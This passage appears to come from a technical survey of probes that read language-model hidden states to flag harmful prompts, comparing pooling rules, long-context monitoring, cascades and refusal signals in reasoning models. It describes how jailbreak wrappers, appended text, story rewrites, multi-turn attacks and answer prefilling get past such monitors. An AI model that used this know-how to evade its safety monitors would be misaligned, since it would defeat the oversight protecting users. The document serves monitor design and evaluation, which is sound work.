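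The probes look worse when words are ranked by unscaled score. Shah and colleagues scored the words in 300 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that can lead a model to write toxic text. The top ten words for the weapon probe at layer 16 included "terrorism" and "security", but also "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman". Nine of those ten were also in the top ten for the data-theft probe at layer 19. The two probes were evidently responding to much the same thing in these texts, often something other than weapons or data theft.

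Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many high-scoring words are harmless and that their probes may capture abstract patterns in the training data. Doda's probes were trained differently and take different inputs, but they also give very high scores to harmless words. High scores on a heatmap can suggest where to look, but showing that they indicate harm requires a comparison with harmless text.

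### A model of the whole sequence

As an alternative to the maximum, Doda models how the hidden states change from token to token. This model uses only the tokens of the user's text and is trained on the same plain prompts as before.

1. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the 64 directions along which the tokens' hidden states vary most. Each token is then described by 64 numbers.
2. A hidden Markov model (HMM) is fitted to the harmful prompts. It treats a text as switching between a few modes, here two. Each mode has its own typical values for the 64 numbers, and the model learns how likely a switch is from one token to the next. The modes are hidden because the model has to infer them, and they are unrelated to a transformer's hidden states.
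3. A second HMM is fitted to the harmless prompts.
4. For a new prompt of T tokens, the score compares how well the two models predict its sequence of vectors:

score = (log p(sequence | harmful model) − log p(sequence | harmless model)) / T

For example, if a ten-token prompt has a log-probability of −820 under the harmful model and −850 under the harmless one, its score is 30/10 = 3. The threshold is the value that best separates the plain training prompts. Doda did not adjust it on wrapped prompts or on XSTest.

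| Model | Wrapped requests flagged | Final-token misses recovered | XSTest questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.1% | 94.4% (236 of 250) | 9.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.0% | 89.8% (106 of 118) | 15.0% |
| OLMo3 7B | 97.0% | 94.5% (310 of 328) | 6.0% |

The model catches more wrapped requests than the final-token probe and raises fewer than half as many false alarms on XSTest. Changing the threshold of a single scoring method can't improve both figures, so the trajectory score separates these two sets of prompts better.

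Doda's evaluation sets can't establish whether the trajectory model separates prompts by harm, because all the wrapped prompts are harmful and all the harmless test prompts are unwrapped. A detector that recognised only the wrappers would do just as well. The same limitation applies to Latent Guard's perfect scores on wrapped requests. The trajectory model's training data contained no wrappers, but wrappers might still resemble the harmful training prompts more than the harmless ones, for instance because they mention rules and breaking them.

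Length is another possible cue. Longer XSTest questions tended to get higher scores, with rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.48. Among wrapped prompts, the correlations were 0.29 on Llama, 0.25 on OLMo3 and close to zero on Mistral. Doda points out that these are weak to moderate, so the score isn't simply a measure of length. But each correlation covers only one kind of prompt. Wrapped prompts are usually much longer than XSTest questions, so even a moderate dependence on length could help the detector separate the two.

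It is also unclear whether token order matters. Doda describes missed prompts as ones where the probe's score is high at the request but collapses by the end. The trajectory model never uses the probe's scores, so it doesn't test for this pattern. Because it has only two modes and its result is averaged over tokens, it may work much like an ordinary classifier that scores each token and takes the mean. The paper compares it with the final-token probe and the maximum, but not with a mean over the user's tokens. Running the model on tokens in shuffled order would be another simple check.

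Doda presents the model as a diagnostic tool, not a monitor. Averaging scores over short windows of tokens is a simpler way to keep early evidence without reacting to every alarming word, and is most useful in long conversations.

### Harmless requests in the same wrappers

People also put innocent requests into elaborate fiction. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) includes a harmless goal, protecting one's own work from piracy, in two film-script settings. A monitor that flags the setting would block such a user, so a fair test needs harmful and harmless requests, each written both plainly and inside a fictional setting.

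In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran this test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless goals and five families of wrapper. Their score also depends on the final prompt token, but uses its attention instead of its hidden state. They inserted three learned vectors near the system prompt, measured how much attention the final token gave them in 20 heads, and trained a classifier on those measurements to recognise harmful prompts.

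On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC for separating harmful from harmless requests was 0.936 for plain requests and 0.803 for wrapped ones. Luo and colleagues' results imply that, on a scale from 0 to 1, wrapping lowered the average score of harmful requests by about 0.22 and raised that of harmless requests by about 0.03. The gap between the two averages shrank from about 0.65 to 0.39.

Wrapping therefore weakened the signal of harm itself, which supports Doda's account of the final-token misses. But most of the gap remained, so at the final token the model could still partly distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one wrapped in a similar way. The result doesn't apply directly to probes on hidden states, and it doesn't show whether earlier tokens would have done better.

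Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built a much larger version of this control. Each pair has a harmful request and a harmless one that differs by a median of seven words. Both requests use the same wrapper, drawn from a set of 261, four of which encode the request so that the deciding words don't appear in plain text. A detector that recognised only the wrapper would score an AUROC of 0.5 on these pairs, however many jailbreaks it flagged elsewhere. The set tests a slightly different token position from Doda's, because every example ends with the same refusal by the assistant.

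Wu and Wei compare two probes on their datasets. One reads only the last token, and the other scores every token at every layer and takes the maximum of the smoothed scores. The last-token probe generally needs fewer labelled examples to approach its best performance, but the larger probe can overtake it when there are many examples. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the two were equally good at judging whether statements are true when trained on about 9,100 examples.

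### Misses among the attacks that work

A missed prompt does no harm if the model refuses it. Doda did not have the models answer the wrapped prompts, so we don't know how many of the misses would have led to harmful answers. Luo and colleagues did generate answers, and their score performed worst on the attacks that most often led to harmful ones.

Llama gave harmful answers to 5 of the 100 plain harmful requests and 27 of the 100 wrapped ones. Among the wrapped requests, successful attacks tended to score lower than failed ones. The AUROC for picking out successes was 0.220, while guessing would give 0.5. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, the filter stopped 31 of the 73 failed attacks but only 4 of the 27 successful ones.

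Luo and colleagues found that low scores were still associated with success after they controlled for the family of wrapper and for each request's score and outcome without a wrapper. This is evidence against the explanation that the successful requests were milder to begin with, which would have made the model more willing to answer them and correctly lowered their scores.

Another explanation is that the final prompt token mainly reflects whether the model will refuse, as Zhao and colleagues found. A score that depends on that token could fall when the model is about to comply, even if its designers trained it on labels of harm. Luo and colleagues did not test this directly, but the pattern also appeared in the plain requests, where the AUROC for success was 0.128, so wrappers can't be the whole cause.

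A final-token monitor's overall detection rate could overstate the protection it gives. If the monitor misses successful attacks more often than failed ones, catching 72% of wrapped requests would prevent fewer than 72% of the harmful answers.

### Harmless text after the request

An attacker can also leave the request unchanged and add harmless text after it. Mohammad and Bayazıt tested two versions of HERALD, their last-token detector, on jailbreak prompts with harmless tokens appended. The table gives F1 on Llama 3.1 8B.

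| Version of the detector | 0 added tokens | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.3 | 85.8 | 85.0 | 83.7 | 81.5 |
| Maximum over layers | 85.9 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 85.0 | 83.8 |

The standard version's F1 falls by 4.8 points at 200 tokens, which Mohammad and Bayazıt call manageable. The detection rate for harmful prompts probably falls by more, because their F1 averages the harmful and harmless classes and only the jailbreak prompts changed. If a balanced test started with an F1 of 86 and false alarms stayed the same, a 4.8-point drop would mean nine or ten more misses per 100 harmful prompts.

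Mohammad and Bayazıt recommend the second version when such attacks are a realistic threat. Their "max-pooling" takes the highest of 32 layer scores, all read at the last token, rather than a maximum over tokens. This halves the loss at 200 tokens, perhaps because the added text affects some layers more than others. When nothing is added, performance is 0.4 points lower. The method can't recover evidence that is present at earlier tokens but missing from every layer at the last token. The experiment did not include a maximum over tokens, so it doesn't show whether reading the request itself would resist added text better.

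### Position or training data?

The misses that Doda found could be due to reading the last token or to training on plain prompts alone. HERALD's results suggest that training matters a great deal. HERALD also reads the last token, but it was trained on WildGuardMix, which is more varied and includes jailbreaks. Its OLMo2 version had an F1 of 98.4 on WildJailbreak, and still reached 96.3 when it used only the last token's score at the final layer.

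The two collections share a source, which makes the test easier, so Mohammad and Bayazıt selected 412 WildJailbreak prompts that overlapped little in wording with the training data and used attack strategies absent from it. On these prompts, F1 was 95.7 for OLMo2 and 93.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures aren't directly comparable with Doda's detection rates, since the prompts and measures differ, but they make it unlikely that the last token generally lacks the information needed to catch disguised requests.

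Luo and colleagues found something similar when they kept the same attention measurements and changed only the training labels. A classifier trained to predict which attacks would succeed had an AUROC of 0.930 on the wrapped harmful requests, compared with 0.220 for the harmfulness score. Its AUROC was 0.875 on wrappers from a family left out of training.

A direct test would be to retrain Doda's final-token probes on harmful and harmless requests in many wrappers, then test them on wrappers left out of training. If the misses largely disappeared, the training data would be their main cause. If they remained while an equally well-trained probe over all tokens detected the harmful requests, the cause would be reading only the final token.

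## How should a monitor read long conversations and real traffic?

A jailbreak template adds some text around a harmful request, but a pasted code base can surround a 20-token request with hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Averaging over all the tokens then leaves the request with almost no effect on the result, while taking the highest score means that one harmless token with a mistakenly high score can get the whole conversation flagged.

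Harmful requests are also rare in real traffic, so false alarms can far outnumber correct detections. Suppose a service handles a million conversations, 100 of them harmful, and its monitor catches half of the harmful ones with a false-positive rate of 1%. The monitor would raise about 10,000 false alarms while finding 50 harmful conversations. An operator who blocks every flagged user would need a much lower false-positive rate, but one who passes flagged conversations to a slower, more accurate checker can tolerate a higher one.

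### Averaging works on texts of ordinary length

McKenzie and colleagues compared all six pooling rules from the earlier table on texts of up to 4,000 tokens. They trained the probes on about 8,000 short texts that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote in pairs, with one high-stakes and one low-stakes version. They dropped texts with ambiguous stakes and many that contained giveaway words such as "minor" or "trivial". The probes read layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 layers.

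The six test collections differ from the training data and from each other. Two contain conversations between users and AI systems, so the probes read both prompts and responses. One contains doctor-patient dialogues, and the other three contain single texts: medical reports, social media posts about mental health, and prompts written to provoke harmful answers.

Attention pooling, the softmax-weighted mean and the plain mean did best, with similar results. The last token did poorly throughout. The maximum and the maximum of rolling means did almost as well as these three on one medical collection, perhaps because a single word can be enough to identify the stakes there. On the other collections, the rules that use every token did better, as expected if the evidence is spread across the text.

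The best probe had an average AUROC of 0.916, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it detected only 43% of the high-stakes texts. The best language-model monitor detected 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither is good enough to be used alone when a false alarm directly affects a user. They consider false-positive rates of 20 to 40% acceptable if an alarm only triggers a closer look, and the probes detect far more at those rates.

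The main argument for probes is therefore that they need much less computation. Attention pooling on Llama 3.3 70B needs 16,384 operations per token. Running the same model a second time as a monitor, with an instruction to judge the stakes, needs about 140 billion, or 8.5 million times as many. McKenzie and colleagues give this monitor's average AUROC as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another, so it is unclear how much the extra computation improves accuracy.

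Some of the probe's mistakes show the problems of long text on a small scale. Adding a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary before a request for help harassing people could lower the score. The probe classified a harmless question about leaving through an emergency exit as high-stakes until the researchers deleted the word "emergency". In a third case, it classified the text as low-stakes because its query vector gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" than to "jammer", the word its value vector responded to.

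Adding as few as 32 labelled texts from the test domains to the training data improved the probes, and adding more made them outperform the 70B monitor. An operator may gain more from labelling some of its own traffic than from choosing among the three leading rules.

### Short training prompts, million-token inputs

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read only the input, at a layer halfway through the model. False alarms are hard to avoid in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders ask similar questions.

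The training data contained 1,928 attacks and 1,206 harmless examples, almost all of them short prompts. For the long tests, the team surrounded other requests with public code repositories until the harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They put the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. They set each probe's threshold on short prompts, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

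The table gives error rates in percent. "Rolling attention" divides the prompt into overlapping windows of ten tokens, takes an attention-weighted average in each window and keeps the highest average. The moving average starts from the same kind of probe as the mean, but uses the highest running average instead of the overall average.

| Monitor | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed long attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks |
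|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.1 | 0.5 | 99.1 | 63.3 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 0.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 |
| Highest moving average | 1.0 | 13.6 | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| MultiMax | 0.3 | 7.8 | 0.4 | 30.5 |
| Rolling attention | 0.7 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 26.3 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 29.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a separate classifier | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.1 | 13.5 |

Mean pooling missed almost every long attack, as expected from dilution. Attention pooling did little better, although it can learn to favour important tokens. In Kramár and colleagues' results, it missed 87.9% of the attacks and flagged none of the harmless long prompts, although they write that it flags too many long prompts.

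This happens because the softmax in attention pooling makes all the weights in a prompt add up to one, so each extra token takes a little weight from the request. Suppose the 20 tokens of a request share one query score and all the other tokens share a lower one. For the request to get half of the weight, its score must be higher by ln(980/20) = 3.9 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, and by ln(899,980/20) = 10.7 in a prompt of 900,000. Training on short prompts does little to make the probe learn such a large gap.

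MultiMax removes this competition between tokens by keeping the highest score for each of several value vectors. It missed 0.4% of the long attacks but flagged 7.8% of the long harmless prompts, and a version with 20 value vectors flagged 82.1% of them. Each vector adds its own maximum, and so another chance of an extreme score. But MultiMax results also varied widely between training runs, which may account for some of the difference.

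Rolling attention computes its weights over ten neighbouring tokens at a time, so harmless text elsewhere can't reduce the weight on the request. A single extreme token has less effect than under MultiMax, because the score also depends on its neighbours. The probe's false-alarm rate of 1.2% on long prompts comes from ten false alarms in 812 prompts, so the true rate could easily be half or twice that.

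Training on long prompts can fix the problem without a new pooling rule. Once the team included them, ordinary attention pooling worked about as well as the changed rule, but it required 22 times the training resources. Attention pooling was already capable of finding a short request in a long prompt, but the probe had not learned to do so from short training prompts.

An automated search gives some further support to rules based on the maximum. The team used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, the search tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at ones resembling MultiMax. The final design flagged 1.7% of the long harmless prompts and missed 4.8% of the long attacks. In repeated resampling, rolling attention nearly always beat ordinary attention pooling, but it was neither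 clearly better nor clearly worse than the AlphaEvolve design.

### Harm spread over several turns

Ten-token windows suit a harmful request that sits in one place, but in the multi-turn attacks, a conversation starts harmlessly or ambiguously and becomes malicious over several turns. Rolling attention missed 26.3% of these attacks, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash. A probe trained on long prompts didn't solve this either, missing 29.3%.

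In principle, a window near the end can hold evidence from the whole conversation, since its hidden states can draw on every earlier turn. The misses suggest that the probes often couldn't recover that evidence there. The highest moving average missed only 5.4% of these attacks, but it seems to have reacted mostly to the subject of security, since it also flagged 75.4% of harmless security conversations that resembled the attacks. Rolling attention flagged 11.5% of those harmless conversations.

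Rewriting an attack as a story had a similar effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned short attack requests into narratives, and a second check confirmed that the model's answers to them were harmful. Rolling attention missed 42.5% of the narratives, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%.

On harmless questions that sound like attacks, such as how a well-known data breach worked, the probe had a false-positive rate of 6.7%, compared with 14.1% for the language model. Over all test sets, a variant of rolling attention had a weighted error of 2.50%, higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.04%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%), although Kramár and colleagues write that it outperforms every language model they tested. The comparison doesn't include a last-token probe, so it doesn't show whether reading only the final prompt token would still work with 900,000 tokens of code.

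### A question at the end of the prompt

The closest thing to that test comes from Anthropic. In 2025, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) compared three linear probes that read only prompts and looked for requests about biological weapons. The probes were trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts. Half were harmful, and many were disguised, for example with jailbreak templates, ciphers or foreign languages.

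- The mean-token probe averages the hidden states over the whole prompt.
- The moving-average probe uses the same training, but scores each token when the monitor runs. At every token the running score moves halfway towards the new one, and the monitor keeps the highest value.
- The suffix probe adds a question to the end of the prompt, asking whether the text contains harmful biological information, and reads only the last token of that question.

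The suffix probe is a last-token probe that reads the end of a question added after the prompt. At an ordinary final prompt token, the model is computing the first word of its response. At the end of the added question, it should gather harm-relevant information from the whole prompt, because the answer to that question depends on it. The probe also reads the same kind of token every time, even if the user has supplied the beginning of the response.

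Cunningham, Peng and colleagues scored the probes with log-space AUROC. It measures the detection rate at false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. Ordinary AUROC gives most of its weight to false-positive rates too high for any operator to accept.

The suffix and moving-average probes performed about equally well. Their performance fell between that of two separate classifiers, which use roughly 2% and 9% of the main model's computation. The mean-token probe did worse than the smallest classifier tested, which uses 0.6%. The researchers attribute this to averaging, which dilutes the signal in long prompts.

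The mean-token and moving-average probes share their training, so the gap between them comes entirely from how the monitor reads the tokens. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, switching from the mean to the moving average cut missed long attacks from 99.1% to 1.7%, but raised false alarms on long harmless prompts from 0.5% to 13.6%. A designer can therefore reduce a mean probe's misses without retraining it, but false alarms may rise.

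The moving average used in both studies halves the weight of earlier scores at each step, so the latest four tokens hold about 94% of the weight, and the highest average is not far from a plain maximum of the scores. Anthropic's version converts each token's score to a value between 0 and 1 before averaging, which may help because one alarming word after a run of scores near zero can raise the average only to 0.5. Kramár and colleagues' formula averages the raw scores, so one extreme token can have a much larger effect.

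The main model must process the suffix's extra tokens, which delays the answer. Cunningham and colleagues put the added computation at about 3% of the main model's, compared with 0.1% for the other two probes, but these figures are only illustrative because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture confidential. Their harmful test prompts included 2,500 from people who had attacked other Anthropic classifiers. Nobody in the study tried to defeat these probes, so the results don't show whether an attacker could, for example, write a prompt that changes how the model responds to the added question.

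### Asking for more than one piece of evidence

A rolling mean over more tokens is a natural way to reduce false alarms from single words. He and colleagues use a version called SWiM (sliding window mean) as their main baseline, which averages the latest 16 token scores. They credit it to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the 2026 Anthropic paper whose training method gives more weight to errors at high-scoring positions. Taking the highest local average is an older idea. McKenzie and colleagues used it in 2025, to their knowledge the first use with probes on hidden states. Kramár and colleagues trace it to text classifiers from 2011 and 2014.

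He and colleagues argue that SWiM still reacts too readily to technical terms in harmless expert discussions. Their own method, SC-TopK, is the one described earlier that averages the eight highest-scoring windows.

The probes read both the user's messages and the assistant's replies. The exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons average about 3,000 tokens. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the researchers report a relative gain of 35.55% in detection rate over strong baselines that also score the text as it arrives. If a baseline caught 50 of 100 harmful exchanges, the probes would catch about 68. AUROC rises only from 0.974 to about 0.982, so it is again a poor guide to performance at low false-positive rates.

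In one of the two biological test sets, the harmful exchanges come from red-teaming and the harmless ones from ordinary chats, so a probe could separate many of them just by recognising biology as a topic. The other set is harder because its harmless conversations are also about biology. SC-TopK led on both sets. On chemical weapons, it improved on SWiM's log-space AUROC by 4.0 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 7.9 for Qwen3 8B and 1.6 for Gemma 2 9B.

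The advantage nearly disappeared on McKenzie et al.'s high-stakes data, where SC-TopK beat SWiM by at most 1.1 points and trailed the best other probe by up to 1.4. He et al. note that these texts average only about 300 tokens and that their labels use a looser definition. The result fits the earlier finding that averaging over the full text works well on this data. Local windows are most useful when the evidence takes up a small part of a long exchange.

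These detection rates are also somewhat idealised, because He and colleagues set the threshold on the test set itself, so that exactly 1% of its harmless texts raise an alarm. Kramár and colleagues fix the threshold beforehand on different data, as an operator must, and their false-positive rates range from zero to more than 80% on the same long prompts. For long text, finding a threshold that holds on new traffic can be as hard as ranking harmful texts above harmless ones.

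When the monitor runs, He and colleagues smooth the window scores again with a moving average that moves a tenth of the way toward each new score. The latest 16 scores hold about 81% of the average's weight, compared with almost all of it in the version that moves halfway. The slower average makes the monitor steadier, but a harmful passage must be longer before the monitor's score rises fully.

### Fixed or learned weights?

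Two papers from 2026 report results that appear to conflict on whether a probe should learn which tokens to weight. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, report large gains from learned weights, while *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* reports that attention pooling does worse than mean pooling in some tests.

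Meyoyan and Del Corro's probes classify prompts using all tokens and all layers. They first combine the tokens within each layer into one vector, then combine the layers. The simplest probe takes a fixed mean or maximum at both steps. The next learns a weight for each token and layer. The largest uses multi-head self-attention, which lets the tokens exchange information before they are combined. The table gives F1 for Llama 3.2 3B on two collections of harmful and harmless prompts. The last column shows results on ToxicChat for probes trained only on WildGuardMix.

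| Probe | Trained parameters | ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat after training on WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pooling | 3,000 | 73.5 | 82.8 | 53.3 |
| Learned weights | 100,000 | 80.5 | 86.0 | 64.8 |
| Multi-head self-attention | 35 million | 84.5 | 88.6 | 72.9 |

On WildGuardMix, reading all tokens beat MULI only when the probe's weights were learned. MULI is an existing method that uses only the model's predictions for the first word of its answer, and therefore reads the final prompt token. It scored 83.8 with the same model, slightly above fixed pooling.

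It is less clear that the gain comes from choosing the right tokens, because each step up the table changes the treatment of both tokens and layers and adds many parameters. Meyoyan and Del Corro also tried about 100 configurations per dataset, which gives designs with more settings more chances to improve.

Picking out individual tokens probably can't be the whole explanation, because the middle probe limits each token's importance score to between −1 and 1 before the softmax. No token can therefore get more than e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of another. In a 500-token prompt, a 20-token request could receive at most 24% of the weight, compared with 4% in a plain mean. In a 900,000-token prompt, it could receive at most 0.02%. This probe would probably fail on Kramár and colleagues' long prompts for the same reason as the mean.

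Self-attention has no such limit, but it compares every token with every other, so a prompt ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. On prompts of up to 512 tokens, Meyoyan and Del Corro measured 26 milliseconds per prompt for the model alone, 31 with learned weights, 40 with self-attention and 123 with Llama Guard 3 as a separate first step. They report F1 and a related measure of precision, but neither gives the false-positive rate an operator would face.

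The tests in *Relative Representations* differ in almost every respect. The probes read only the model's responses, and they predict whether Llama Guard 3 would classify the exchange as unsafe. The main purpose is to reuse one model's probe on another, so most of the probes take as input the angles between the current hidden states and those for 600 reference examples, called anchors, rather than the hidden states themselves. These angles give different models a common set of coordinates.

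Attention pooling did clearly worse than the mean only with these anchored inputs, so the result is not a general argument against learned weights. With ordinary hidden states, the two methods had similar AUROC and similar detection rates at low false-positive rates. The mean's detection rate there, at a 10% false-positive rate, was 86.0% on BeaverTails, a collection of safety-related prompts, and 68.6% on ToxicChat.

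Scarce data may explain part of the failure. Each probe had 600 training prompts, and unsafe responses were much rarer than safe ones, so there were few examples for learning which tokens matter. Giving unsafe responses more weight in training improved attention pooling substantially but didn't close the gap. On BeaverTails, the gap was largest for long responses, where the probe has more tokens to weight.

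McKenzie and colleagues also found that the best rule depended on the training data. The mean was strongest with small training sets, while attention and softmax needed more examples to overtake it. Kramár and colleagues found that attention pooling did as well as any other design on public datasets where the training and test texts came from the same source. Learned weights therefore seem worthwhile when the operator has many labelled examples that resemble the traffic in both length and content. With few examples, the mean is the safer choice for short texts, and a local window is safer for long ones.

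### Passing doubtful cases to a larger model

Three of the teams also tested probes in combination with a language-model monitor. The probe reads all the traffic, and the larger model checks only part of it. Cunningham and colleagues compute the cost as

total cost = cost of the probe + f × cost of the larger model

where f is the share of harmless prompts that the probe passes on. If the probe costs 0.1% of the main model's computation, the larger model costs as much as the main model, and f is 5%, the total is 5.1%. In their tests, a moving-average probe in front of their largest classifier cut its cost more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance.

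Kramár and colleagues score each prompt with a probe. Their system accepts prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the rest to a second model. When that model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide and many overlap.

McKenzie and colleagues send the texts whose scores are closest to the median to a larger model. With this rule, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B matched its performance on the full set while reading only 40% of the texts. But half of the texts in their test sets are high-stakes, so the median falls roughly where the two classes meet. In real traffic, almost everything is harmless, so the conversations near the median are ordinary harmless ones, and checking them would waste compute. The researchers don't recommend this selection rule for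 deployment.

The probe's pooling rule matters even when the larger model is good, because that model never receives the prompts the probe dismisses. At the thresholds in Kramár and colleagues' tests, a first stage with ordinary attention pooling would have let 87.9% of the long attacks through unchecked. A lower threshold would help only if long attacks still scored above long harmless prompts, and averaging over 900,000 tokens leaves little difference between their scores. Cunningham and colleagues add that an attacker who knows about the arrangement only needs to make the weaker model confident enough that the prompt is harmless.

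## Where is the signal once the model reasons and answers?

The final prompt token is the last position a monitor can read before the model starts writing. Each token the model writes then adds another position the monitor can read.

At these later positions, a monitor can check for a harmful answer rather than a harmful request. If a user asks how to build a bomb and the model refuses, the request is harmful but the answer is not. The same prompt can also lead to different answers, because a model usually picks its words partly at random. The hidden state at the final prompt token is the same each time, so a monitor that reads only that state gives every answer the same score.

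### The first words of the answer

The opening of an answer strongly affects whether the rest is harmful. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the base models, which had no safety training. Given the text of harmful answers, the chat and base models' next-token predictions differed most over the first few tokens and were much the same further into the answers.

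The team also tested prefilling, which means writing the start of the answer for the model. When they began the Llama 2 base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For the chat models, the share rose from near zero to over 50% when the team began their answers with tokens from a harmful one.

If the opening matters this much, the hidden state at the first answer token might predict whether the full answer will be harmful. In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026; not the Wang and Wei of *False Sense of Security*) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Each model answered prompts from five safety collections, and the researchers kept only the answers on which all three language-model judges agreed. The judges saw the full answers but not the prompts, so a refused request for bomb instructions counts as safe, although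 a probe for harmful requests should flag it.

Their detector, also called ForeSight, reads the state after the first answer token in four steps.

1. At each layer, the researchers train a linear classifier with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.
2. They keep the entries of the hidden state with the largest weights, enough to make up 35% of the total weight.
3. They group entries that vary together across the training prompts and average each group.
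4. They join the averages from all layers, giving more weight to layers that did well on validation data, and a small neural network turns them into a verdict.

On one collection, this reduced 92,160 numbers to 648 and raised F1 from 73.5 to 78.5.

ForeSight has the highest reported F1 in nine of ten comparisons, but those comparisons are partly unfair. ForeSight's F1 appears to be averaged over both classes, while the figures for Latent Guard, the monitor from Zhao and colleagues, match an F1 for the harmful class alone. One version of Latent Guard has an F1 of 33.3 on a collection where its accuracy is 91.0%, which is impossible for a two-class average. Converting Latent Guard's figures to the two-class average shrinks ForeSight's mean lead over it from about 19 points to about 8.

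Some test sets also contain very few harmful answers. Qwen3 gave only nine answers that were unanimously judged harmful to the 550 prompts in the HarmEval collection. Judging by the reported scores, the test set had only one harmful answer, which ForeSight caught while raising one false alarm. ForeSight also does worse on unfamiliar data. When the team trained the Llama version on one collection and tested it on the other four, its average F1 was between 42 and 59.

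A monitor may get more information from the first answer token than from the final prompt token, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The researchers trained a probe on the first answer token and found that it was less accurate when applied to the final prompt token. Probes often do worse at positions they weren't trained on, so a fair comparison would train a separate probe on the final prompt token.

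ForeSight seems to use more than the model's choice of opening word. A retrained version of MULI, which uses only the model's predictions for that word, did worse on every collection. Some of ForeSight's false alarms came from sensitive prompts that received safe answers, so the first answer token evidently still carries information about the request, which a detector can mistake for a sign of a harmful answer.

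The team also tried replacing the first token when ForeSight's score was high. This produced answers judged safe in 17 of 25 cases where Llama had given a harmful answer. They call the result preliminary and don't report how many answers would have become safe if they had drawn another first token at random.

### The refusal cliff

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so the answer's first word may come hundreds of tokens after the prompt. A fixed group of template tokens marks the end of the reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) reports that in some models, signs of an upcoming refusal persist through the reasoning and then disappear at these template tokens.

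They measure this with a probe that estimates the probability of refusal from the hidden state hₜ at token t:

refusal score = σ(w · hₜ + b)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, so the score lies between 0 and 1. The team trained the probe on 256 examples, using the last layer's hidden state at the final template token after the reasoning. The positive examples were AdvBench requests that the model refused, and the negative ones were harmless requests that it answered. The probe was more than 95% accurate on held-out examples. They then applied the probe to every token, from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

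In models with weak safety training, the score for harmful requests rose gradually, levelled off, and then fell sharply over the last few tokens. Yin and colleagues call this fall the refusal cliff and examine it most closely in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, two small models that DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning of its larger R1 model. Phi and Qwen3-Thinking models, which have stronger safety behaviour, showed little or no fall, and their scores sometimes rose at the end.

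The paper shows the size of the fall in graphs but doesn't give an average. In one experiment, switching off certain attention heads more than doubled the final score in some cases. Since the score can't exceed 1, it must have been below 0.5 in those cases before the heads were switched off.

Yin and colleagues conclude that these models recognise a harmful request and intend to refuse it until something suppresses the intention. The probe can't establish this, because all its positive examples are both harmful and refused. A low score at the final template token, where the team trained the probe, reasonably predicts that the model will comply. But during the reasoning, a high score might mean only that the text is about something harmful, even if the model was never going to refuse.

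Experiments on attention heads provide some causal evidence. The team passed each head's output at the cliff through the probe separately and found a few heads that lowered the refusal score. Switching off 3% of the heads reduced the attack success rate to below 10%. With all heads active, attacks on the two distilled models succeeded 31 to 32% of the time on JailbreakBench and 19 to 38% on WildJailbreak. These heads therefore seem to help the model comply. However, the published formula scales a head's output at every token, so the effect may not come from the template tokens.

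Cutting the reasoning short also made the cliff smaller and refusals more common. The template tokens were still there, so the reasoning before them must contribute to the cliff.

The researchers then used the cliff to choose training data. From about 40,000 safety examples, they picked the 700 where the score fell furthest from its peak in the reasoning. Fine-tuning on these reduced attack success on JailbreakBench to 3.0% for the Qwen model and 5.0% for the Llama model, compared with 1.0% and 2.5% after training on the full set. Their main comparison doesn't include training on 700 randomly chosen examples, so the benefit of selecting by the cliff is unclear.

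### When the reasoning settles the outcome

Another way to find where a model decides to refuse is to restart its reasoning from different points and see how the answers change. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025, revised 2026) did this without a probe in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*. They first tested whether the reasoning matters by generating five chains of thought for each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, then five answers from each chain. A language model scored the answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

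The table gives the average standard deviation of these scores, first over all the answers to a prompt and then over answers that share a chain of thought.

| Model | Same prompt | Same prompt and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
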